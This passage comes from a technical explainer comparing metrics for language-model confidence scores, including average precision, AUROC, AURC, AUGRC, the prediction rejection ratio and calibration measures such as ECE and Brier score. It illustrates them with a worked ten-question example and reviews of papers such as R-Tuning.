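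Other software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. If the curve starts at a precision of 1, as it often does, System A gets 0.833 and System B gets 0.700, even though System B's two stated percentages contain no information about which answers are right. In the extreme case, a model that gets 60% of its questions right and states 95% confidence in every answer would score 0.80 with straight lines and 0.60 with the step formula.

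In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) used biological data to compare ten tools that calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). For one classifier that could only answer yes or no, the tools gave six different values, ranging from 0.416 to 0.684. The step formula generally gave the lowest values and straight lines the highest. In data from a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, the same team came first of 13 by some calculations and last by others. A language model that can only say "sure" or "unsure" creates the same problem, although the classifiers in the study were not language models.

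Chen and colleagues advise against straight lines and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and its method, not just the metric. scikit-learn's documentation distinguishes AP from the straight-line area and says that the straight-line area can be too optimistic, though scikit-learn's AP function used straight lines before version 0.19. Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the documentation for another library, describes the step formula as equivalent to AUPRC. When there are thousands of answers and each has a different score, the steps are tiny and the two versions give nearly the same result.

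An older kind of interpolation can hide the errors that AP is good at revealing. It replaces the precision at each right answer with the highest precision found there or anywhere further down the ranking. System A's six values all become 6/7, which raises its AP to 0.857, while System B's AP rises only to 0.875, so the penalty for a confident error in first place almost disappears.

Missing scores also complicate evaluation. *ReFIne* computes its metrics only on outputs that include a confidence score. On AIME-2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the ordinary model used for comparison gave one less than 7% of the time, and *ReFIne* rightly dismisses that model's seemingly high AUROC. AP would be no more meaningful there, and its baseline would be the accuracy on that small subset, not on the whole test.

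### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) applied AP to models trained to refuse questions they can't answer. The paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning on example questions and answers teaches a model to guess, because the examples answer every question, including some whose answers the model never learned in its earlier training. R-Tuning labels each example by whether the model already knew the answer.

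The untuned model first answers every training question once. Questions it answers with a match to the reference answer go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. Each training example contains the question, the reference answer and the words "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Examples from the certain set end with "I am sure", and the others end with "I am unsure". The model learns to predict the answer and the closing phrase.

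The examples give the correct answer even when they end with "I am unsure", so the phrase marks a question that the untuned model got wrong. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answers in the uncertain set with refusals such as "It is not known". When the model refuses, there is no answer to grade, so Zhang, Diao and colleagues kept both the answer and the phrase in their main method.

The confidence score is graded, even though the phrase has only two forms. After the trained model answers a new question, a program adds the same closing question and the words "I am", then reads the probability of each continuation. The score is a weighted combination of the probability of "sure" and the probability of the answer. This is similar to P(True), except that the model was trained on what the phrase should mean.

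The comparison model, Vanilla, was trained on the same questions and answers without the phrases, and its score was the probability of its answer. Both methods started from three early open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tests were ParaRel, a set of short factual questions (such as a politician's country of citizenship), and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. "In-domain" questions came from the subject areas used in training, and "out-of-domain" questions came from other subject areas.

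| Test | Model | R-Tuning AP | Vanilla AP | Difference | Vanilla accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.23 | 92.89 | +0.34 | 60.58 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 93.64 | 93.32 | +0.32 | 63.72 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 94.44 | 94.00 | +0.44 | 66.53 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 | +0.99 | 38.68 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 | −3.47 | 43.38 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 | +13.18 | 41.82 |
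| MMLU, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.96 | 24.19 | +0.77 | 21.12 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 59.05 | 58.16 | +0.89 | 33.25 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 68.87 | 51.93 | +16.94 | 42.97 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 26.08 | −1.33 | 23.93 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 66.38 | +2.31 | 38.56 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 67.38 | +10.03 | 51.19 |

R-Tuning has the higher AP in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the gains are uneven. Six of the ten are below one point, and some of those may be sampling error. The three gains above ten points all involve LLaMA-13B, a model with which Vanilla ranked its answers unusually badly. On in-domain MMLU questions, Vanilla's accuracy rose from 33% to 43% between the 7-billion and 13-billion models, while its AP fell from 58 to 52. Part of the 17-point gap therefore comes from Vanilla's poor ranking. On MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B was about as accurate as guessing among four options,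 and neither training method gave it a useful ranking.

R-Tuning can change a model's answers as well as its confidence scores, so a higher AP might come partly from higher accuracy. We can't correct for this directly because the paper reports R-Tuning's accuracy only on the questions it was willing to answer, but we can use the table to estimate roughly how much accuracy could explain. Vanilla's rescaled AP for OpenLLaMA-3B on in-domain ParaRel is 0.82. If that stayed the same, an increase of about two percentage points in accuracy would be enough to raise AP by 0.34. For LLaMA-13B on in-domain MMLU, accuracy would have to rise from 43% to about 63% to explain the whole gap. That is implausible, so R-Tuning very probably improved the ranking there, but the in-domain ParaRel results are weak evidence of any improvement.

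A second version, R-Tuning-U, doesn't need reference answers to choose the labels. The untuned model answers each training question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get the label "I am unsure". Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with Vanilla-C, an ordinary fine-tuned model whose score is the agreement among ten sampled answers. R-Tuning-U had the higher AP in all twelve comparisons, and this time the paper reports the accuracy of both methods. For LLaMA-13B on in-domain ParaRel, R-Tuning-U had an AP of 95.39 and an accuracy of 70%, compared with 89.40 and 66% for Vanilla-C. The rescaled scores are 0.84 and 0.69, so better accuracy explains only a small part of the gain in AP.

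Another test kept Vanilla-C's answers but scored them with R-Tuning-U's probability of being sure. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because only the scores differ. The learned phrase did worse than agreement between samples in ten of twelve cases. For LLaMA-13B on out-of-domain ParaRel, AP was 50.52 with the phrase and 69.12 with agreement. One likely reason is that the phrase reflects how hard a question was for the model that learned it, which may have little bearing on another model's answer. This also suggests that R-Tuning-U's advantage did not come from the phrase alone.

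In a larger experiment, the models were trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on those five and a sixth. R-Tuning had the higher average AP at all three model sizes, but scored higher in only 12 of the 18 individual comparisons. With LLaMA-7B, the averages were nearly equal, at 69.11 with R-Tuning and 68.94 without it, but the results on individual datasets differed widely. R-Tuning scored almost 16 points higher on HotpotQA, where the questions require reasoning across several documents, and about 10 points lower on both MMLU and WiCE, a test of whether evidence supports a claim. These averages also mix datasets with different accuracies, which Boyd and colleagues warn against.

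*R-Tuning* prints a formula that multiplies the rise in recall from k to k + 1 by P(k), the precision before the new answer, instead of the standard P(k + 1). This may only be a misprint. On the ten-question example, the printed formula would give System A 0.592 instead of 0.735. System B's score would depend on the value chosen for P(0), the precision of an empty list, which has no natural definition. On a set as large as in-domain ParaRel, with 5,584 questions, the two formulas can differ by at most about 0.3 points, and probably differ by much less.

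R-Tuning has done less well in later work. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) tested it on models that receive retrieved documents with each question. R-Tuning had the best F-score for refusals, but it made the model refuse more questions that it should have answered, and the precision of its answers fell. Extra caution would explain the additional refusals, but it would normally raise precision, so the fall suggests that R-Tuning made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in that setting.

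### AP in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers usually report AP or AUPRC alongside other metrics. Zhang, Shi and colleagues report AUROC, AUPRC and the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers. They also report each model's accuracy on each dataset, so readers can work out the random baseline, without which AUPRC is hard to interpret.

*STEP* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2026) reports the area for both right answers and errors. Its method, which applies to multiple-choice questions, cuts off the model's written reasoning after each step and reads the probability of the answer the model eventually gives. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to later steps. All the scoring methods compared use the same answers, so differences in accuracy can't affect the order of the methods.

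Results on the reading test Belebele show why both versions are useful. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, got 90% of the questions right, so a random ranking of its answers would score about 90 for right answers and about 10 for errors.

| Scoring method | AUPRC, right answers | AUPRC, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 91.04 | 12.04 |
| Share of steps that favour the final answer | 97.23 | 49.76 |
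| *STEP*, with more weight on later steps | 97.45 | 46.54 |

Entropy was hardly better than chance in the column for errors, although it was only about six points behind the other methods for right answers. The other two methods switch order between the columns, as Systems A and B did; *STEP* is 0.2 points ahead for right answers and 3.2 points behind for errors. The model got only about 90 of the test's 900 questions wrong, so even the larger difference depends on how the methods ranked a small number of errors.

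## How do other ranking metrics differ from average precision?

On the ten-question example, AP puts System B well ahead of System A, at 0.855 against 0.735. Several other ranking metrics give the two systems equal scores, and one can put either system first, depending on how the evaluator computes it. The results differ because the metrics weight errors differently depending on their place in the ranking. Some metrics also increase with accuracy, so a model can improve its score without ranking its answers any better.

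### Selective prediction

Most of these metrics come from the study of selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold. Chi-Keung Chow, whose 1957 paper dealt with character recognition, set out the classic version of this problem in 1970 by assigning a penalty to refusal. In the simplest case, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer, and some amount ε between the two for a refusal. The best policy is to refuse whenever the probability of being wrong is above ε, which is the rule in *BAS* and in Kalai and colleagues' proposal with t = 1 − ε. Their threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a refusal penalty of 0.25, a quarter of the penalty for an error.

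A refusal can be hard to weigh against an error, because the two often do different kinds of harm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) discusses two versions of the reject-option problem that don't require a numerical weight for refusals. Pietraszek's version, from 2005, limits selective risk, the error rate among the answered questions, and maximises coverage, the share of questions answered. Franc and colleagues add a version that sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between the two quantities in 2010, and later papers cite them for the risk-coverage curve, which an evaluator traces by moving the confidence threshold from strict to lenient.

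Franc and colleagues prove that the same strategy solves all three problems. The system answers when the probability of an error is below a threshold, refuses when it is above, and may choose at random when the two are equal. Only the threshold differs between the problems. A confidence score therefore only has to put the answers in the right order, since an operator can find the threshold afterwards from graded examples.

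### Two curves that cross

These are the full risk-coverage curves for the ten-question example:

| Questions answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, selective risk | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| System B, selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

The curves cross at four questions, with System B better below that point and System A better at five, six or seven. Which system is better also depends on the limit a user sets on selective risk. With a limit of 15%, System A can answer seven questions and System B only three. At 10%, System B can still answer three, but System A can't answer any.

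When two curves cross, a metric that reduces each of them to one number has to favour some users over others.

### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer ranks higher, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. System A ranks one error first and the other three last, so all six right answers rank above three errors, which puts 18 pairs in the right order. System B ranks its errors fourth, fifth, ninth and tenth. Three right answers rank above each of the first two errors, and all six rank above each of the last two, which also makes 18. Both systems have an AUROC of 18/24, or 0.75.

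Unlike AP, AUROC is about 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the model's accuracy. Also unlike AP, it has the same value whether the evaluator is looking for right answers or for errors.

AUROC measures only ranking, so it can fall when a model improves. Suppose a developer retrains System A so that its ninth- and tenth-ranked answers become right but keep their low scores. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.375 because the two new right answers rank below both remaining errors. A user who wants good answers would still prefer the retrained system.

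### Why AP and AUROC disagree

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both metrics in the same form. In terms of confidence scores, take each right answer and let f be the share of all errors that rank above it. Let c be the share of all answers that rank at or above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − mean of f,

AP = 1 − (1 − accuracy) × mean of f/c.

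The division by c is the only difference that depends on the ranking. In System A, one of the four errors ranks above every right answer, so f is 0.25 at every right answer and AUROC is 0.75. AP divides by c, which is 0.2 at the right answer in second place and 0.7 at the one in seventh, so the same error counts 3.5 times as much against the second-place answer as against the seventh.

McDermott and colleagues also prove what happens when a developer fixes one small mistake, by swapping an error with a right answer directly below it. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is, while AP rises more for a pair nearer the top. Each example system has one such pair:

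| Swap | Gain in AUROC | Gain in AP |
|---|---|---|
| System A, places 1 and 2 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| System B, places 5 and 6 | 0.042 | 0.022 |

McDermott and colleagues reject another common reason for preferring AP, that it is the better metric when the classes are imbalanced, meaning that one label is much rarer than the other, as errors are for a strong model. Their theorems hold at any balance of labels, so rarity alone is no reason to choose AP. In a review of more than 1.5 million papers, assisted by a language model, they found that researchers often made the claim without a citation or credited it to papers that don't argue it.

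The choice of metric should depend on how the ranking will be used. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing methods without a specific use in mind, because there is then no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another. AP suits cases where false positives, meaning wrong answers that the system accepts, are especially harmful. If rejecting correct answers is worse, the metric should give more weight to correcting mistakes lower in the ranking.

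When errors are rare, AUROC can make a system look better than it seems to its users. Suppose a model gets 10 answers wrong out of 1,000 and its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.95. On average, about 50 right answers rank below any given error, so a person who checks answers starting with the least confident will read many right ones. AP for errors would reflect this. Imbalance makes the problem more visible, but the reason to choose AP is still how the scores will be used, as McDermott and colleagues recommend.

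They also object to AP on data that mix several groups. If positives are much more common in one group, correcting a ranking error within that group will tend to raise AP most. In simulations with positive rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AP favoured the group with the higher rate, and in one version it made the ranking within the other group worse. Results on four real datasets about people were mixed where the two groups had similar rates, and clearer where the rates were far apart. None of these experiments used language models. For language models, the likely equivalent is a test that mixes easy and hard subjects, where a developer could raise AP for right answers mainly by improving the ranking on the easy ones.

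### AURC and excess AURC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over every possible number of answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula,

AURC = (1/n) × Σ r(k),

where r(k) is the selective risk of the k most confident answers and the sum runs from 1 to n. Lower is better. Averaging each row of the risk table gives 0.358 for System A and 0.225 for System B. A random ranking scores about the error rate, here 0.40, so System A is again barely better than chance.

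AURC is closely related to AP. 1 − AURC is the mean precision over all ten places, while AP is the mean over only the six places that hold a right answer. Errors at the very bottom of the ranking therefore raise AURC but don't affect AP. AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so it improves from 0.358 to 0.327 when the developer retrains System A, even though AUROC falls.

Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk a user should expect if the user's coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Few users would be as likely to want a model to answer one question in ten as nine in ten.

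Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, work out how much each error adds. An error in place j is among the accepted answers whenever the system answers j or more questions, so its contribution is

(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n).

With ten questions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the score, one in fifth place adds 0.085, and one in last place adds 0.010. System A's confident error accounts for most of its score of 0.358. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 7.5 times as much as the average across all places, and one halfway down adds about 0.7 times as much.

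Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced AURC in 2018, along with excess AURC, which is meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. With six right answers and four wrong ones, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.113, so the excess is 0.245 for System A and 0.113 for System B.

The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. The invented method that ranks half of the right answers first has an AUROC of 0.75 at any accuracy. On a large set of questions, though, its excess AURC is 0.029 at 90% accuracy, 0.100 at 60% and 0.127 at 30%. Someone who used excess AURC to compare a strong model with a weak one would conclude that the strong model ranked its answers far better, even if both had the same AUROC. As with AP, this problem doesn't arise when several methods score the same answers.

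### The argument against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC penalises confident errors too heavily. AURC is based on selective risk, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system has accepted it. They agree that this is the right measure for a patient who has just received an accepted diagnosis, but an evaluator averaging over thresholds is judging the system before it has accepted or refused anything. They would instead use the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted, which they call generalised risk.

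In the example, generalised risk is the number of accepted errors divided by ten, instead of by the number of accepted answers. If System A answers one question, its selective risk is 100% but its generalised risk is 10%. System A has one more accepted error than System B when each answers one, two or three questions, and System B has one more when each answers five, six or seven. These differences cancel under generalised risk, but System A's selective risk is 100, 50 and 33 percentage points higher than System B's at one, two and three answers, and only 20, 17 and 14 points lower at five, six and seven.

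The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is 0.14 for both systems. This uses the trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines starting from zero. (Simply averaging the ten values gives 0.16 for both.) An error's contribution now falls in equal steps, from 0.095 in first place to 0.005 in last. For right-or-wrong labels, Traub and colleagues derive an identity:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²,

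where acc is accuracy. For Systems A and B this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. The 0.08 is what a perfect ranking would score, and the 0.06 is the cost of imperfect ranking. AUGRC therefore rewards both accuracy and ranking, but once accuracy is fixed it contains exactly the same information as AUROC.

(Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two randomly drawn answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and outranks a right one. By their own identity it is half that probability.)

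Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It should reflect both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. Its measure of ranking quality should depend on how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one.
4. It should work with any kind of confidence score.
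5. It should work with measures of error other than right or wrong.

By their assessment, AUROC fails the first, second and fifth, AURC fails the second and third, and AUGRC meets all five.

An invented System C shows a possible effect of failing the second requirement. It ranks three right answers first, then four errors, two right answers and one more error. Its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.68, both lower than System A's. Yet its AURC is better, at 0.317 against 0.358, because its first three answers are right. Its AUGRC is worse, at 0.205 against 0.14.

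Traub and colleagues compared two scoring methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that one had better accuracy and better ranking, but AURC was better for the other. Much of this discrepancy came from a handful of the 446 errors, which were made with high confidence on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Because AURC gives so much weight to the most confident answers, it is also very sensitive to labelling mistakes.

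They then compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which methods made the top three on five of the six. The rankings under each metric were stable when they resampled the test data, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of metric therefore matters in practice, but the results don't show which ranking is better. The study didn't include language models.

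### The case for weighting the top

The second and third requirements favor AUROC. The third measures ranking quality by counting swaps, as AUROC does, and the test of the second holds AUROC fixed. Any metric that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking will fail both by design. Whether that is a flaw in the metric depends on whether confident errors are worse than other errors.

Errors among a model's most confident answers sometimes matter more than other errors. A company might send those answers straight to customers and give the rest to its staff. If it automates three answers in ten, System A gets one of the three wrong and System B gets none wrong. The two systems have the same AUROC and AUGRC, so the company would be right to ignore both metrics and compare selective risk at 30% coverage, which is the error rate among the answers it automates. People may also check high-confidence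 answers less carefully, which makes errors there more likely to do damage.

AUGRC counts a confident error more than a doubtful one because the confident error is accepted at more thresholds. AURC adds to this difference by dividing the errors at each threshold by the number of accepted answers. That makes sense for the company that automates three answers in ten, but the full AURC also includes coverage levels so low that hardly anyone would use them, and a single error has the most influence at those levels. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases where some coverage levels are irrelevant. It would be simpler for the company to report selective risk over the range of coverage it might choose.

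Weighting errors by their place in the ranking is only a rough way to account for harm. A wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong line in an algebra exercise, even if both answers have the same confidence score. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that AURC and excess AURC can't reflect such differences. If a system ranks a minor error second and a serious one ninth, swapping them leaves both metrics unchanged.

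Their own metric, UtilityAUC, uses weights that fall in equal steps, as in AUGRC, and multiplies them by the gain or loss from giving each answer instead of refusing. If a right answer earns 1, an error costs L and an unnecessary refusal costs C, the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is at least

(L − C)/(1 + L).

If the penalty for an error is 9, the threshold probability for answering is 0.9 when refusals have no penalty and 0.7 when an unnecessary refusal has a penalty of 2. If every error has the same penalty, the best ranking orders answers by their probability of being right, as it does for AURC. If penalties differ, an answer to a dangerous question should rank below an answer to a harmless one that is equally likely to be right.

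It is difficult to determine how much harm failure on each question would do. Lei and colleagues had language models compare questions four at a time and pick the ones where failure would do the most and the least harm. On 1,500 questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the judgements of 25 people. This is high enough to show that the harm varies between questions, but the order is still a rough basis for choosing between two systems with similar scores.

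### The prediction rejection ratio

Many papers on language models report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), but they don't all calculate the same thing. The common formula, as *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives it, compares areas under a curve of quality against the share of answers rejected:

PRR = (method − random) / (perfect − random).

Random rejection scores 0, perfect rejection scores 1, and a ranking worse than chance is negative. The variations lie in the curve.

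In the version of PRR used in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020), an oracle replaces each rejected answer with a correct one. The error rate therefore falls even when answers are rejected at random, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes that this makes the random curve a falling straight line. With right-or-wrong labels, the rejection curve is the same as the generalised risk curve, and PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Both example systems have a PRR of 0.50.

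Newer papers usually plot the mean quality of the answers that remain after rejection, so the curve for a random ranking is flat. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the whole range of rejection rates, which gives about 0.15 for System A and 0.61 for System B. This score is AURC rescaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The rescaling removes the effect of accuracy better than the subtraction in excess AURC does. The method with an AUROC of 0.75 at any accuracy scores 0.69, 0.67 and 0.65 at accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30%.

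Other papers stop once half of the answers have been rejected. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) argues that rejecting more is usually impractical, and *ReDAct* (2026) does so to avoid inflating quality through excessive rejection. On the ten-question example, averaging over zero to five rejections gives 0.71 for System A and 0.31 for System B. This reverses their order because it leaves out the three rejection counts at which System B was better.

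Both choices are defensible, but a paper needs to state the range it used because PRR values computed over different ranges aren't comparable. PRR's main advantage is that it can use graded quality scores, such as those for translations or summaries, while AUROC and AP need a cut-off to convert them to right or wrong.

### Good AUROC, poor results at strict targets

System A's AUROC of 0.75 does not show that its selective risk never falls below 14%. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) call this kind of limit a risk floor and found it in real scoring methods in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions. For each target error rate from 5% to 30%, they used graded questions to find the threshold that let the model answer the most questions while meeting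 the target. They then measured the error rate at that threshold on 150 other questions. The target calibration error is the average distance between the measured error rates and their targets.

For Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of seven methods, at 0.81, but it could not reduce selective risk to 15% without refusing nearly every question. Combining it with a classifier trained on the model's activations gave a slightly lower AUROC (0.79), but also a lower excess AURC (0.114 against 0.132) and a lower target calibration error (0.061 against 0.071). These gaps are small for 150 questions, and the risk-coverage curves are better evidence than the averages.

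The cause is clearest in Qwen3 4B's trivia answers, where the model often gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples. Many right and wrong answers therefore tie at a semantic entropy of zero, the most confident score. No threshold can separate them, so the error rate among these tied answers is usually the lowest that any threshold can reach. AUROC gives half credit for each tied pair of right and wrong answers, and it can stay high if the method ranks the remaining answers well.

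Adding the classifier didn't reliably fix the problem. For Qwen3 4B on the biomedical questions, the combination had the highest AUROC of the seven methods, 0.72, but missed its targets by 0.39 on average, twice as much as semantic entropy alone. A good ranking can also fail to yield a usable threshold when accuracy is low. Gemma 3 4B got only 17% of the medical exam questions right, and although the combination had an AUROC of 0.79, it apparently found no usable threshold for any target up to 30%. In other cases the metrics agreed. For Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, semantic entropy had the best AUROC, excess AURC and target calibration error.

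These models are small, so the results don't establish how often stronger ones have the same problem. Target calibration error also depends on whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another, not only on the ranking. But the arithmetic behind a risk floor applies to models of any size, and the floor wouldn't be visible in AUGRC either, because AUGRC contains no more information about the ranking than AUROC does. Someone with a strict error target needs to know how many questions a method can answer while meeting that target.

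### Matching the metric to the question

Lower is better for selective risk, AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC, and higher is better for the rest.

| Metric | System A | System B | What it rewards | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 3 answers | 33% | 0% | Both | How often will accepted answers be wrong at my chosen coverage? |
| Coverage at 15% selective risk | 70% | 30% | Both | How many questions can the system answer within my error limit? |
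| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | Ranking | How often does a right answer outrank a wrong one? |
| AP, right answers | 0.735 | 0.855 | Ranking, but its baseline rises with accuracy | Are the most confident answers right? |
| AP, errors | 0.850 | 0.768 | Ranking, but its baseline falls with accuracy | Will a person checking the least confident answers find mostly errors? |
| AURC | 0.358 | 0.225 | Both, with most weight on the top | What is the average error rate among accepted answers if any coverage is equally likely? |
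| Excess AURC | 0.245 | 0.113 | Mostly ranking, but still affected by accuracy | How far is AURC from that of a perfect ranking of the same answers? |
| AUGRC | 0.14 | 0.14 | Both | What share of all questions gets a wrong answer that the system accepts, averaged over coverage? |
| PRR, oracle version | 0.50 | 0.50 | Ranking | How much of the possible gain from sending doubtful answers to a perfect expert does the method achieve? |
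| PRR, remaining answers, full range | 0.15 | 0.61 | Mostly ranking | How much of the possible gain in the quality of the remaining answers does it achieve? |
| PRR, remaining answers, first half | 0.71 | 0.31 | Mostly ranking | How much of that gain does it achieve if I reject no more than half? |

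## Does a good ranking make the stated confidence trustworthy?

AP, AUROC, AURC, AUGRC and PRR depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so they cannot show whether the scores themselves are accurate.

Suppose System B gives its ten answers scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and so on down to 0.90. A second version keeps the answers in the same order but spreads the scores out, from 0.95 and 0.85 down to 0.05. Both versions have an AP of 0.855 and an AUROC of 0.75, but a reader would see very different confidence levels. The high scores average 94.5%, although only 60% of the answers are right, and the wrong answer in fourth place gets 96%. The spread scores average 50%, which is a little too low, and the same wrong answer gets 65%.

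### Measuring the numbers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

The best possible ECE is zero. All ten of the high scores fall in the top bin, so their ECE is 0.945 − 0.6 = 0.345. The ECE of the spread scores depends on the number of equal bins. It is 0.10 with one bin, 0.25 with two, 0.22 with five and 0.38 with ten. With ten bins, the spread scores look worse than the high ones only because each answer is alone in its bin, where accuracy has to be 0% or 100%. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero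 and von der Wense, 2026) warns that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (s − y)², where s is the confidence score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the result is 0.348 for the high scores and 0.213 for the spread scores. Log loss is the mean of −ln s for right answers and −ln(1 − s) for wrong ones. It is 1.12 for the high scores and 0.58 for the spread scores. The two measures differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer with a score of 0.9999 adds almost 1 to the Brier total but 9.2 to the log loss total, and log loss has no upper limit.

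Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states s, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at s = p. The second term remains even when the stated probability is exactly right, and it is largest for answers with an even chance of being right. This makes Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracy.

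ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a percentage with each answer. The best Brier score was 0.103, and five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. That is not necessarily a sign of bad calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% would score 0.25, although it is just as well calibrated as the guesser and twice as accurate. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which does show miscalibration, because stating its overall accuracy every time would have scored at most 0.25. The study also concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score and that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, are both 0.103 to three decimal places, so this is weak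 evidence.

### Calibrated scores that rank nothing

If System B states 60% for every answer, its ECE is zero however many bins there are, although all ten answers are tied.

| | High scores | Spread scores | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.600 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.345 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.348 | 0.213 | 0.240 |
| Log loss | 1.12 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

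The constant score has the best ECE. It comes second of the three on the Brier score and log loss, so even on these metrics, a score with no information about individual answers beats one that ranks answers decently but overstates confidence.

A standard decomposition from weather forecasting separates these effects:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a),

where a is overall accuracy. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the scores separate answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong. The constant score has no calibration error and no resolution, which leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

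Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something close to this in real models. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 on factual questions and mathematics, and compared three kinds of confidence on 842 questions where all three were available:

| Confidence score | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
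|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. The models got 28% of these questions right, and after recalibration their stated confidence stayed near that figure. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never went above 50%. Sample agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, which more than made up for its larger calibration error. ECE also depends on the number of bins. With ten bins instead of fifteen, the classifier's ECE drops from 0.050 to 0.034, almost level with stated confidence.

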